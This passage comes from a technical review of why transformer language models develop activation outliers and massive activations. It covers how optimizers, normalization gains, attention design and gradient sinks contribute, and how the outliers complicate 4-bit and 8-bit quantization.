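The sizes of these effects are less reliable than the pattern. Each configuration has a single figure with no spread across seeds, so the rise from 230 to 381 may not mean that OrthoAdam makes outliers worse when gains are present. The 40% drop under Adam is also modest compared with the disagreement between studies, because the models of Elhage and colleagues and of He and colleagues had, if anything, higher kurtosis without gains.

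It is less clear how gains could produce outliers by themselves. One possibility is a feedback loop, in which large values in a channel make its gain train faster, and a larger gain makes the weights that read the channel train faster. Kaul and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't train a model with SGD and per-channel gains, which would show whether gains can produce outliers without coordinate-wise rescaling.

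In an earlier experiment by He and colleagues, switching a standard pre-norm model from AdamW to SOAP was enough to reduce the kurtosis of channel RMS to 5.1. That model presumably had ordinary gains, so its outliers should have survived under the either-or rule. SOAP takes its axes from the gradients, whereas OrthoAdam's are random, and the two groups measured different kinds of kurtosis. Either difference might explain the mismatch, but for now the rule describes Kaul and colleagues' models better than it describes transformers in general.

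### Attention adds a separate source

Even with OrthoAdam and single-scale RMSNorm, returning to ordinary softmax raised kurtosis from 3 to 323, so the choice of softmax seems to be a third factor. Kaul and colleagues examined its effect in longer runs, training 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models for 320,000 steps, all with single-scale RMSNorm, and measuring the first token separately from the rest.

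| Changes from Adam and ordinary softmax | Kurtosis at the first token | Kurtosis at other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Softmax-1 only | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| OrthoAdam only | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 |

OrthoAdam removed most of the outliers at later tokens but hardly changed the first token. Softmax-1 cut the first token's kurtosis by two thirds but did not reduce it at later tokens. OrthoAdam therefore acts on outlier dimensions, and softmax-1 acts on massive activations. The kurtosis of 323 in the shorter runs probably also reflects the first token, though that ablation reports only one figure per model.

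Softmax-1 is mathematically equivalent to adding an extra key and value fixed at zero, as Sun and colleagues did. Massive activations still formed in their model, but in Kaul and colleagues' model the largest value at the first token fell from about 7,000 to 1,100, close to the 970 at other tokens. Neither group explains why the results differ.

The LLaMA-2 results are odder, because OrthoAdam alone barely changed the kurtosis. At the first token it was 435.8, against 435.0 with Adam, and at other tokens it was 169.5, against 170.0. Changing both the optimizer and the normalization reduced it to 4.2 at the first token and 6.9 at other tokens. Two models trained with different optimizers would rarely agree this closely by chance, so someone should repeat the OrthoAdam run before anyone relies much on it.

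The combined recipe works in larger models. In a GPT-2 with 1.4 billion parameters, kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 at the first token and from 352 to 3.0 elsewhere, while perplexity changed only from 13.4 to 13.3.

These runs also give some evidence on whether the optimizer creates large components or only lines them up with channels. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the largest value at the first token fell from 56,798 to 182. If the new recipe had only spread the old component over all 2,048 channels, a typical entry would be about $56{,}798/\sqrt{2048}\approx 1{,}255$, and the largest would be around 4,500. The observed 182 is about 25 times smaller, which suggests that the component itself shrank. But at the other tokens of a 350-million-parameter model, the largest value fell from 3,801 to 333, close to the 400 or so that spreading alone would give. Neither comparison is decisive,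 because the overall scale of a pre-norm stream is arbitrary.

### Muon and the Outlier-Safe recipe

Rotating Adam's axes is one way to keep its speed without favouring the stream's channels. Another is Muon, an optimizer from 2024 that updates each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average $M$ of the matrix's gradient, as SGD with momentum does. This average can be written as $M=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ hold perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds their strengths, called singular values. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1 and uses $UV^\top$ as its step. If $M$ has one direction with strength 1 and another with strength 0.01, the step is about equally large along both. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) says that Adam adapts its step size for each parameter, while Muon adapts it across the gradient's singular directions.

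Muon does not favor particular channels. If the residual stream is rotated by $Q$, the gradient average $M=U\Sigma V^\top$ for a matrix that writes to the stream becomes $QM=(QU)\Sigma V^\top$. Muon's step then changes from $UV^\top$ to $QUV^\top$, so it rotates with the stream, as SGD's step does.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combined Muon with two changes to the architecture, one of which is single-scale RMSNorm. They considered removing the learned scale altogether, but one fixed setting slowed early training badly and another made later training unstable.

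The other change concerns the embedding matrix. Park and colleagues kept Adam for this matrix because Muon would have slowed training by another 6% and earlier work had found that Adam converges better for embeddings. But embeddings write directly to the stream, so Adam's bias toward coordinate axes could still affect the stream's channels. To prevent this, the researchers put a learned square matrix $P$, which starts as a rotation, between the embeddings and the stream, and another before the unembedding. The stream starts as $Pe$ instead of $e$, so the axes along which Adam updates $e$ are no longer the stream's channels. Multiplying $P$ into the embedding matrix after training leaves an ordinary transformer.

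Park and colleagues tested the parts on LLaMA-style models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. They report excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution.

| Optimizer for the layers | Optimizer for the embeddings | Single-scale RMSNorm | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | no | no | 1,818.56 | 11.4 |
| Muon | Adam | no | no | 1,575.12 | 11.4 |
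| Muon | Muon | no | no | 361.35 | 11.7 |
| Muon | Adam | no | yes | 703.23 | 12.3 |
| Muon | Adam | yes | no | 66.69 | 11.2 |
| Muon | Adam | yes | yes | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Using Muon for the layers alone lowered kurtosis by only 13%. Using it for the embeddings as well lowered kurtosis to 361, so the Adam-trained embedding matrix seems to account for much of what was left. Outliers remained even when every weight matrix was trained with Muon, which has no preferred axes.

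Normalization gains are the obvious remaining candidate cause. Starting from the model with Muon layers and Adam embeddings, single-scale RMSNorm alone cut kurtosis by 96%, and the embedding projection alone cut it by 55%. Together they left a kurtosis of 0.04, compared with about 30 if their effects had multiplied. As in Kaul and colleagues' ablation, the outliers disappeared only when everything that favours the outlier channels had been removed.

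The Muon experiments are weaker evidence than they seem that the gains themselves cause outliers. Muon works only on matrices, so gain vectors usually stay with Adam. Replacing per-channel gains with one number therefore also removes some of the last parameters that Adam updates channel by channel. Kaul and colleagues' design avoids this problem because OrthoAdam rotates the gradient of every parameter, and gains still brought outliers back.

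Park and colleagues also left out two useful combinations. One is Adam with single-scale RMSNorm, which Kaul and colleagues found still had outliers. The other is Muon everywhere with single-scale RMSNorm, which would be a good test of the either-or rule because that model would need no embedding projection if the rule is right.

The Adam baseline may also look worse than it would have with a lower learning rate. Its peak rate was 0.005, five times the higher rate in He and colleagues' experiments, where lowering the rate reduced kurtosis.

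Park and colleagues then trained the full recipe on 1 trillion tokens, alongside an Adam model of the same size. Kurtosis stayed low throughout the full-recipe run, and Muon processed tokens at 97.9% of Adam's speed. Before quantization, the full-recipe model scored slightly lower, averaging 44.4 across ten benchmarks against 45.9 for the Adam model, which was ahead on nine of the ten. The two recipes had been level at 100 billion tokens (41.4 and 41.5). With only one model of each kind, it's impossible to tell whether the optimizer, the normalization or chance made the difference.

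The outlier-free model still had attention sinks. In the Adam model, the queries and keys of sink heads had most of their magnitude in a few channels, and most tokens got strongly negative attention scores. In the outlier-free model, the magnitude was spread across many channels, and the scores were more balanced. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so both sets of scores can direct spare attention to one token.

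Park and colleagues kept ordinary softmax and saw no massive activations, which conflicts with Kaul and colleagues' finding that ordinary softmax restores high kurtosis even with OrthoAdam and a single scale. The two groups' models differ in optimizer, embedding projection and position encoding, among other things, and no experiment has isolated which of these differences matters. But Park and colleagues' result rules out the idea that attention sinks always require massive activations.

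### Why some Muon models still have large activations

Other results from 2025 and 2026 seem to conflict on whether Muon removes outliers. Most of the conflict comes from differences in the models' other components and in where the studies measured outliers.

Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with up to six optimizers and measured the max-to-median ratio at the input to the last linear layer. A higher learning rate raised the ratio for every optimizer. Muon had the lowest ratio, which agrees with Park and colleagues that Muon helps, although models with the lowest ratio can still have outliers. Despite their low ratio, Muon's models degraded when quantized to 4 bits.

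Shampoo had the highest ratio of the six, which is surprising because it doesn't rescale individual weights, and He and colleagues got low kurtosis by running AdamW in Shampoo's axes. The architecture may be one reason. Vlassis and colleagues used the OLMo 2 design, which normalizes each layer's output just before adding it to the stream. With ordinary RMSNorm in that position, the gains multiply everything the layers write, so they can enlarge a channel directly with any optimizer. The results may also differ because the ratio describes only one place in the network, whereas He and colleagues averaged over layers.

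*S2D* reports large activations under both AdamW and Muon, but Muon was used only to fine-tune SigLIP2, a vision model that Google had already trained at length with an Adam-type optimizer. The activations were also measured inside a feed-forward layer, after its first matrix, where they have privileged axes by design. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model trained with Muon from scratch would have outliers in its residual stream.

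The same paper suggests why fine-tuning with Muon wouldn't help much. It breaks down the largest activations by the singular directions of the weight matrix that produced them. In layer 9 of SigLIP2, the strongest direction supplied 88% of the magnitude, compared with 18% in CLIP, an earlier model that had much less training. Muon takes steps of similar size in every direction, so it doesn't particularly shrink one that is already dominant. When *S2D* added a penalty on the largest singular values to AdamW fine-tuning, the largest activation in that layer fell from 1,166 to 615.

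Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) originally reported in *Advancing Model Refinement* that language models fine-tuned with Muon lost less accuracy under 4-bit quantization than models fine-tuned with Adam. They later explained in a correction notice that the training software had silently replaced both optimizers with AdamW, so the comparison contains no Muon results.

Large companies now pretrain with Muon in a setup close to the second row of Park and colleagues' ablation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models that used Muon, and describes the usual practice as training the embeddings and output projections with AdamW. In Park and colleagues' ablation, a model trained this way with per-channel gains had an excess kurtosis of 1,575. Unless their developers changed the normalization too, these models probably still have outlier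 dimensions.

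## Why training keeps the outliers: rescaling through normalization

Adam's step sizes and learned gains help explain why large values collect in single channels, but not why training keeps those values even though weight decay constantly pulls the weights that produce them toward zero. Qiu and colleagues propose that the outliers are useful. In their account, called outlier-driven rescaling, a model uses one very large channel to control how strongly all the others reach the next layer. This control comes from the division inside normalization, and the gain only supports it.

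### How one channel shrinks the others

In a pre-norm model, scaling a token's whole vector doesn't change its normalized copy, but making one entry very large shrinks the other entries in that copy, because it raises the RMS that they are divided by.

In a residual stream with 2,048 channels whose entries are typically about 1 in size, the RMS is about 1, so normalization barely changes the entries. If one channel rises to 93, the RMS rises to about 2.3 and normalization shrinks the other entries to about 0.44. If that channel rises to 200, they shrink to about 0.22.

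The outlier is still large after normalization, about 41 in the first case. Division alone therefore weakens the other channels but not the normalized copy as a whole, whose RMS is always 1 before gains are applied. To weaken the next layer's whole input, the outlier must also be suppressed, which a tiny gain on that channel does.

Qiu and colleagues turn this into a bound. Write $\lVert x\rVert$ for the length of the stream vector, $r=|x_j|/\lVert x\rVert$ for the share of that length in the outlier channel $j$, and $g_{\max}$ for the largest gain in absolute value. Suppose the outlier's own gain is at most $\epsilon\,g_{\max}$. Since $\mathrm{RMS}(x)=\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt d$, the mean square of the normalized output $y$ is

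$$\mathrm{RMS}(y)^2=\frac1d\sum_i g_i^2\,\frac{x_i^2}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)^2}=\sum_i g_i^2\,\frac{x_i^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

The fractions $x_i^2/\lVert x\rVert^2$ add up to 1. The outlier has $r^2$ of the total and the other channels share $1-r^2$. Replacing each gain by its upper limit gives

$$\mathrm{RMS}(y)\le g_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2r^2}.$$

Without an outlier, $r$ is close to 0 and the bound is $g_{\max}$. Suppose the outlier channel holds 0.9 of the length ($r=0.9$) and its gain is 0.01 of the largest ($\epsilon=0.01$). Then $1-r^2=0.19$ and $\epsilon^2r^2\approx0.0001$, so the output's size is at most about $0.44\,g_{\max}$. With $r=0.99$ it is at most about $0.14\,g_{\max}$. If the outlier's gain were as large as the others ($\epsilon=1$), the bound would stay at $g_{\max}$ however large the outlier grew.

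A large component in any direction would raise the RMS just as well, provided the next layer's weights ignored that direction. Rescaling can therefore explain why a model has a large component but not why the component sits in one channel. Gains make a single channel convenient because one small gain can mute it, while muting a direction spread over all channels takes a coordinated change in every matrix that reads the stream. This might be why per-channel gains brought outliers back in Kaul and colleagues' OrthoAdam models, though no experiment has tested that explanation.

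### Tiny gains in Qwen models, large gains in BERT

The gains in Qiu and colleagues' models fit this explanation. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, channel 304 was large at every token. Most gains stayed near 1, but the gain on channel 304 was far lower in every layer and reached 0.004 in one. In that layer, the gain would reduce a normalized outlier of 41 to 0.16.

In BERT, by contrast, channel 308 has an unusually large gain. The post-norm design can explain the difference, because a gain of 0.004 applied to the stream itself would nearly erase the channel after every layer, and the next layer would have to write it again. In a pre-norm model, each layer scales down only its own copy, so the outlier can stay in the stream. The division shrinks the other channels in both designs, but Qiu and colleagues tested only pre-norm models. They also suggest that BERT's outliers largely correspond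 to massive activations, which is hard to reconcile with Kovaleva and colleagues' finding that the outliers appear in up to 95% of tokens.

Muting is weaker in other pre-norm models. In McClendon and colleagues' 51-million-parameter model, the eight largest channels at the sink token had gains between 0.65 and 0.84, against a median of about 1.25. The gain on the largest channel started at 1 and fell to 0.69 as the channel grew, which suggests that the model learned to mute a channel that was already growing. But with $r=0.9$, a gain of 0.69 among gains of 1.25 would cut the output only to about 0.66 of its usual size.

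Typical gains also vary between model families. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, found gains generally above 1 in models with softmax attention, and below 1 in models with linear attention and in Qwen3-Next. A gain of 0.7 can therefore be small in one model and ordinary in another, so the size of the outlier's gain relative to the others matters more than its absolute value.

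### Limiting, moving and replacing the outliers

If outliers are useful, removing them should hurt performance unless something else replaces them. Qiu and colleagues tested this on models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 120 billion tokens. Their second baseline uses gated attention, as Qwen3-Next does. The gate removes most massive activations, so mainly outlier dimensions remain.

| Model | Peak learning rate | Largest activation | Final loss |
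|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 0.0043 | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, stream clipped at 1,000 | 0.0043 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard, stream clipped at 100 or 10 | 0.0043 | – | training diverged |
| Standard, Dynamic Tanh for normalization | 0.0005 | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 0.0043 | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated, stream clipped at 1,000 | 0.0043 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated, stream clipped at 10 | 0.0043 | 10 | 1.960 |
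| Gated, Dynamic Tanh for normalization | 0.002 | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated, Dynamic Tanh with its own gate | 0.002 | 53 | 1.969 |
| Gated, PreAffine | 0.0043 | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated, GatedNorm | 0.0043 | 430 | 1.951 |

A loss difference of 0.01 corresponds to a perplexity difference of about 1%. The table gives one figure per model and no spread across seeds, so differences of 0.003 are suggestive at best.

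Clipping caps the size of every value in the residual stream during training. With standard attention, a cap of 100 or less made training diverge. With gated attention, even a cap of 10 worsened the result by only 0.003. Most of the damage therefore comes from disturbing the massive activations that support attention sinks. Outlier dimensions seem to help much less, and the word "essential" in the paper's title is too strong for them.

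Clipping is also a weaker test than it looks, because the overall scale of a pre-norm stream is arbitrary. A model with a cap of 10 could shrink its ordinary channels to about 0.1 and keep an outlier a hundred times larger. Measuring the largest activation wouldn't reveal whether this happened.

A less direct way to limit outliers is to change the feed-forward layers. Standard models use SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of the input after passing one through an unbounded function. Replacing that function with a sigmoid, which stays between 0 and 1, gives the older GLU design. With standard attention, the change cut the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. With both gated attention and GatedNorm, GLU had a lower loss than SwiGLU (1.948 against 1.951). Part of SwiGLU's usual advantage may therefore come from how easily it produces large values.

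PreAffine moves the large value out of the stream. It multiplies each channel by a learned number before normalization:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda\odot x).$$

If $\lambda$ is large for one channel, a moderate value in the stream becomes an outlier just before the division. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, $\lambda$ reached 7.19 in channel 1326, while the normalization's ordinary gain on that channel was only 0.06. With a multiplier of 7.19, a stream value of 13 has the same effect as the value of 93 in the earlier example. The largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988, and no channel stayed large across tokens. The PreAffine model still had a surge of large activations early in training, which faded after about a tenth of the run, perhaps because $\lambda$ needed time to grow.

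GatedNorm supplies the rescaling directly. Given the normalized vector $y$, it computes

$$y'=\sigma\big(W_{up}\,\mathrm{swish}(W_{down}\,y)\big)\odot y,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, swish is a smooth function that suppresses negative values, and the two small matrices pass through a bottleneck of 16 numbers. Each channel gets a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. GatedNorm had no early surge in the larger model, and its most extreme ordinary gain was 0.73. With the gates available, the model no longer needed to mute any channel after normalization. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, the larger model scored 54.8 with GatedNorm and 52.7 without it.

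A variant of GatedNorm tests this account more directly. It scales the whole vector by a single factor, much as an outlier does, rather than scaling each channel separately. The variant reduced outlier dimensions about as much as the full version did, but its loss was no better than the baseline's. Outliers therefore seem to become unnecessary once the model can scale each token's input in another way, while GatedNorm's better performance probably comes from its finer control over channels.

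The account also depends on how the outlier's size varies across tokens. If channel 304 had the same effect on every token, the model could get the same rescaling from smaller weights in the next layer, without an outlier. An outlier adds something only if it weakens some tokens' inputs more than others'. Qiu and colleagues' gates can do this, but their results don't show how much the outliers in their models did, or explain why training needs such rescaling.

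They kept Adam throughout, so outliers can be reduced a great deal without changing the optimizer. This doesn't conflict with the evidence that Adam lines large components up with channels, because removing a reason to have a large component leaves Adam less to line up. Changing the optimizer instead also works. The models that Park and colleagues trained with Muon had almost no outlier channels and matched an Adam model's perplexity at 100 billion tokens. Those models may not need rescaling, or they may do it with a direction spread over many channels, which kurtosis can't detect. Comparing the largest directions in the Muon and Adam models would help show which explanation is right.

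### Why removing normalization is cheap in some experiments and costly in others

Dynamic Tanh replaces normalization with a function that acts on each channel separately,

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)_i=\gamma_i\tanh(\alpha x_i)+\beta_i,$$

where $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. The function tanh flattens out for large inputs, so its output is bounded. Nothing divides one channel by a quantity that depends on the others, which means that an outlier can't rescale its neighbours. If that is what outliers are for, they should disappear, and in Qiu and colleagues' standard model the largest activation fell from 6,000 to 73. But the loss rose by 0.25, which corresponds to a perplexity about 29% higher.

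He and colleagues found that removal barely affects the loss. Their Outlier Protected block, which has few outliers and no normalization before its layers, matched the loss of a standard pre-norm model even at 7 billion parameters. That run lasted only 6 billion tokens, but a 1.2-billion-parameter model also closely matched its baseline over 90 billion tokens.

The two groups removed different things. He and colleagues started from two known benefits of normalization and kept both by other means.

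1. In a pre-norm model, the stream grows with depth while each layer's input stays the same size, so each layer's output is small relative to the stream. The new block's multiplier on the outputs, roughly one over the square root of the number of layers, has the same effect.
2. Normalization before attention keeps attention scores from growing very large. Without this limit, softmax can put nearly all the weight on one token, a failure called entropy collapse. The normalized queries and keys prevent this.

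The block therefore still contains some normalization, though it acts on the short query and key vectors and not on the whole stream vector.

Dynamic Tanh replaces neither measure. When Qiu and colleagues added gated attention, which can limit what attention contributes, their Dynamic Tanh model tolerated much higher learning rates and its loss fell from 2.216 to 2.041. A gate after the tanh lowered the loss to 1.969, only 0.018 higher than the GatedNorm model's. Both groups' results suggest that a transformer can do without normalization if other parts take over its functions.

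The learning rate accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Qiu and colleagues' baseline used a peak rate of 0.0043, and their plain Dynamic Tanh model trained only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. They didn't report a normalized model at that rate, so the extra loss of 0.25 includes the effect of training more slowly. He and colleagues used 0.001 at 1.2 billion parameters and 0.0003 at 7 billion.

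A third experiment points to the learning rate. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained LLaMA-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using AdamW at a peak rate of 0.0003. With Dynamic Tanh in place of normalization, perplexity was 10.0 instead of 10.1, and the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153. Normalization may therefore help mainly by allowing high learning rates. However, the models differ in other ways, and nobody has compared the two kinds of model over the same range of rates.

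Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the largest activation and the share of attention heads with a sink, so their results concern only massive activations. They also tried keeping RMSNorm and adding a second one to the output of each layer, which limits how much any layer can add to the residual stream. The largest activation fell to 520 and perplexity improved slightly, to 9.8. The share of heads with sinks barely changed, and with Dynamic Tanh it rose from 46% to 61%. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that attention sinks don't need massive activations, although normalization makes massive activations a convenient way to produce sinks.

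Combining the block from He and colleagues with a different optimizer reduces outliers more than either change alone. In a model with 125 million parameters, the block with AdamW had a kurtosis of 12.0 at a high learning rate. Replacing AdamW with SOAP lowered it to 1.2, compared with 5.1 for the standard pre-norm model with SOAP. Perplexity was slightly better with the new block, at 14.71 compared with 14.80.

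### Outliers and tokens that look alike

He and colleagues connect outliers to signal propagation, which describes how similar the vectors for different inputs become as they pass through a network. In the extreme case, called rank collapse, every token has nearly the same vector and later layers can't distinguish them. In their equation, kurtosis is one of two terms whose sum must equal the total similarity between tokens. For $n$ tokens, that total is about $n$ times larger when all tokens are identical than when they are unrelated, so very similar tokens allow very large outliers.

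Kurtosis, which measures how extreme the outliers are, and the average similarity between tokens rose together in practice. In a pre-norm model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the highest kurtosis, over 1,000, also had the highest average similarity, over 0.8. Both peaked at about the same point in training, and shrinking the layers' outputs reduced both. When He and colleagues put one LayerNorm back before the unembedding of their own model, similarity and kurtosis rose in the same last few blocks.

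They conclude that poor signal propagation encourages outliers, though they say the argument isn't fully rigorous, since the total could go into the other term. The correlation is also consistent with outliers causing the poor signal propagation. If two tokens have the same outlier channel, with the same sign and 0.9 of each vector's length, and their other entries are unrelated, their cosine similarity is about $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. An outlier dimension therefore makes tokens similar whatever caused it, so the similarity and the kurtosis may both reflect one large shared component.

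Normalization can still encourage such components. It removes the size of the shared component but keeps its direction, and if the gain then scales down the outlier channel, the tokens differ again in the next layer's input. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.81 in the stream can be almost unrelated once the next layer's gain has scaled down channel 304. High similarity in the stream may therefore harm a pre-norm model much less than one would expect from the cosine.

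*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves that massive activations compress the representations, which then vary along fewer directions. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that attention sinks and massive activations together prevent tokens from mixing too much information. These results are compatible because one enormous vector at the first token can dominate the statistics of a whole text without making the other tokens alike. Neither result applies directly to outlier dimensions, which are present at most tokens.

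### Gradients at a heavily attended token

Once a massive activation dominates its token's vector, making it larger hardly changes the normalized copy. In the example of 2,600 and 1,500 in two of 4,096 channels, doubling both leaves their normalized values almost unchanged. The forward pass therefore does little to explain values in the thousands. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, looked for the reason in the backward pass, which computes the gradients used in training.

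An attention layer's output at token $t$ is an average of value vectors $v_s$ with weights $a_{ts}$. During the backward pass, the same weights carry gradients in the other direction:

$$\nabla_{v_s}L=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,\nabla_{y_t}L,$$

where $y_t$ is now the attention output at token $t$. Suppose 1,000 later tokens each give half their attention to the first token. Any component that their gradients share arrives there 500 times over. Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink. They measured it in models they trained themselves and in four public ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The gradient at the first token's normalized input was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

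Normalization then weakens this gradient on its way back to the stream. Adding 0.1 to an entry of a vector with an RMS of 1 changes the copy by about 0.1, but the same addition to a vector with an RMS of 47 changes it by only about 0.002. Gradients shrink by the same factor, so

$$\lVert\nabla_xL\rVert\le\frac{g_{\max}}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\,\lVert\nabla_{N(x)}L\rVert,$$

where $N(x)$ is the normalized copy. In Chen and colleagues' models, the gradients that attention amplified most were also the ones that normalization weakened most, and the total gradient in the stream changed little from layer to layer.

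They tested the idea with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector $v$ by $\lVert v\rVert^2/(\lVert v\rVert^2+C)$, with $C$ learned for each attention head. Sink tokens usually have small value vectors, so V-scale shrinks their values and gradients far more than those of other tokens. In a 300-million-parameter model, it reduced the first token's typical gradient from about 40 times to 5.6 times the average for the next tokens. The attention sinks remained, but the massive activations shrank.

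V-scale also changes the forward computation, so Chen and colleagues trained a control that used the ordinary values in the forward pass and the V-scale gradients in the backward pass. Massive activations shrank by a similar amount. This is good evidence that the gradients at sink tokens contribute to massive activations, since the control was designed to differ from the baseline only in those gradients.

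The account is less complete about how the activations grow. Training reduces a loss that has no term rewarding small gradients, so a large vector's weakening of gradients doesn't explain what makes the vector large. The bound also gives only a minimum size for a given amount of weakening. As McClendon and colleagues point out, it predicts neither a peak nor the later decline they observed.

McClendon and colleagues also checked which quantity controls the weakening by deleting large channels at the sink token one at a time. The product of the token's RMS and its gradient stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 whichever channel they deleted, so the gradient depended on the vector's total size. In another test, they enlarged either the largest channel alone or the top 16 together, raising the RMS by the same amount in both cases. Resumed training removed 73% of the excess in the first case and 71% in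 the second. They ran this test only on their 51-million-parameter model, where many channels are of comparable size.

Like Qiu and colleagues' bound, this mechanism would work equally well if the large component were spread over many channels. The gradient bound holds for any token, so an outlier dimension should weaken gradients throughout a text. But Chen and colleagues measured only the first token, and their account depends on concentrated gradients, which ordinary tokens don't receive.

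## What outliers cost in quantization and how they are handled

Outliers matter to engineers mainly because they interfere with quantization, which stores or computes a model's numbers with few bits. Small integers take less memory, and if both the weights and the activations (the values passing between layers) are integers, the hardware also multiplies them faster. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin et al., 2022) estimates that going from 16 to 8 bits halves memory use and nearly doubles the speed of matrix multiplication. But numbers that are rounded together share one step size, which the largest number sets, so an outlier makes the rounding coarser for all the others.

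### How one large value coarsens the rest

The simplest scheme divides every number in a matrix $X$ by a step $\Delta$ and rounds to the nearest integer:

$$\bar x=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|X|}{2^{N-1}-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. With 8 bits the integers run from −127 to 127.

Suppose the largest value is 60. With 8 bits, the step is $60/127\approx0.47$ and a value of 3 becomes the integer 6, so all values between −3 and 3 share 13 levels. If the largest value were 3, the step would be about 0.024 and the same values would have 255 levels. With 4 bits, the integers run only from −7 to 7, so an outlier of 60 makes the step 8.6 and everything between −3 and 3 rounds to zero.

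Asymmetric schemes also subtract a constant, the zero-point, so that the integers cover the range from the smallest value to the largest. This helps when most values lie on one side of zero, but not when one value is 20 times larger than the others.

### Why each channel can't have its own step

The obvious fix is to give the outlier channel its own step, but fast hardware doesn't allow it. A layer multiplies an activation matrix $X$, with a row for each token and a column for each channel, by a weight matrix $W$. If each token $t$ has a step $\Delta_t$ and each output $k$ has a step $\Gamma_k$ for its weights, then

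$$\sum_j X_{tj}W_{jk}\approx \Delta_t\,\Gamma_k\sum_j \bar X_{tj}\,\bar W_{jk}.$$

Both step sizes factor out of the sum, so the hardware can add up integer products and rescale once at the end. If each channel $j$ had its own step size, it would stay inside the sum, and the hardware would have to rescale every product before adding it.

A separate quantization step for each token helps little with an outlier dimension, because the large value occurs at nearly every token. It helps more with a massive activation, because only the one or few tokens that have it are affected. Xiao and colleagues compared the options on Meta's language model OPT-66B, which averaged 69.5% accuracy on four tests at 16 bits. With 8-bit activations, accuracy fell to 33.1% with one step for the whole matrix and 32.9% with one per token. In a simulation with one step per channel, it was 69.4%.

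Weights are easier to quantize than activations. They don't change after training, so engineers can examine them in advance and round them carefully. Xiao and colleagues also found them fairly evenly distributed. Activations depend on the text, so engineers have to set the step sizes using sample texts or calculate them at run time.

### Keeping the outlier channels in 16 bits

An early solution was to leave the outliers out of the rounding. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, split each matrix multiplication in two:

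1. Find every channel in which at least one token has a value above 6 in size.
2. Multiply those channels by their weights in 16-bit arithmetic.
3. Multiply all the other channels in 8-bit arithmetic.
4. Add the two results.

In models with up to 13 billion parameters, at most seven channels needed 16 bits, which added about 0.1% to memory use. The 13-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.45 at full precision. Ordinary 8-bit rounding raised this to 19.08, which is worse than a model half the size. Keeping the outlier channels in 16 bits and rounding the rest to 8 bits brought it back to 12.45.

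Dettmers et al. saw outliers spread to all layers at around 6.7 billion parameters and described this as a phase shift. Elhage et al. and He et al. have since found strong outliers in models with 130 to 200 million parameters. So 6.7 billion parameters is probably the size at which outliers in the models Dettmers et al. studied became large enough to break 8-bit rounding, rather than the size at which outliers first appear.

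The split also slowed smaller models, and Xiao and colleagues note that it is hard to run efficiently on accelerator chips. Some later methods still use extra precision for a few channels, but most remedies change the numbers before rounding.

### Moving the difficulty into the weights

SmoothQuant, the method of Xiao and colleagues, divides each activation channel $j$ by a factor $s_j$ and multiplies the weights that read it by the same factor. The product doesn't change. In a pre-norm model the division needs no extra work at run time, because dividing the normalization gain by $s_j$ has the same effect. (Wei and colleagues' gain migration for BERT also moves a per-channel factor into the next layer's weights.) The factor is

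$$s_j=\frac{(\max|X_j|)^{\alpha}}{(\max|W_j|)^{1-\alpha}},$$

where $X_j$ holds the activations in channel $j$ on sample texts and $W_j$ holds the weights that read it. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much of the difficulty moves to the weights, and 0.5 worked well for most models.

Suppose the largest magnitude is 60 in the outlier channel, 3 in the ordinary channels, and 0.6 in the weights applied to each channel. With $\alpha=0.5$, the outlier channel's factor is $\sqrt{60/0.6}=10$ and the others' is $\sqrt{3/0.6}\approx2.24$. Dividing the activations by these factors reduces their maximums to 6 and 1.34, so with 8 bits the ordinary channels get 57 levels instead of 13. Multiplying the weights by the same factors raises their maximums to 6 for the outlier channel and 1.34 for the others. If all the weights share one step, those for the ordinary channels drop from 255 levels to 57.

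Xiao and colleagues report that their method runs up to 1.56 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic with negligible loss of accuracy. They also used it to run a 530-billion-parameter model on a single machine with eight GPUs.

Rescaling works poorly at 4 bits because, in the same example, ordinary activations and ordinary weights would each have only 5 levels. As *DFRot* (2024) points out, scaling moves the outliers to the weights without eliminating them.

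### Rotating the stream before rounding

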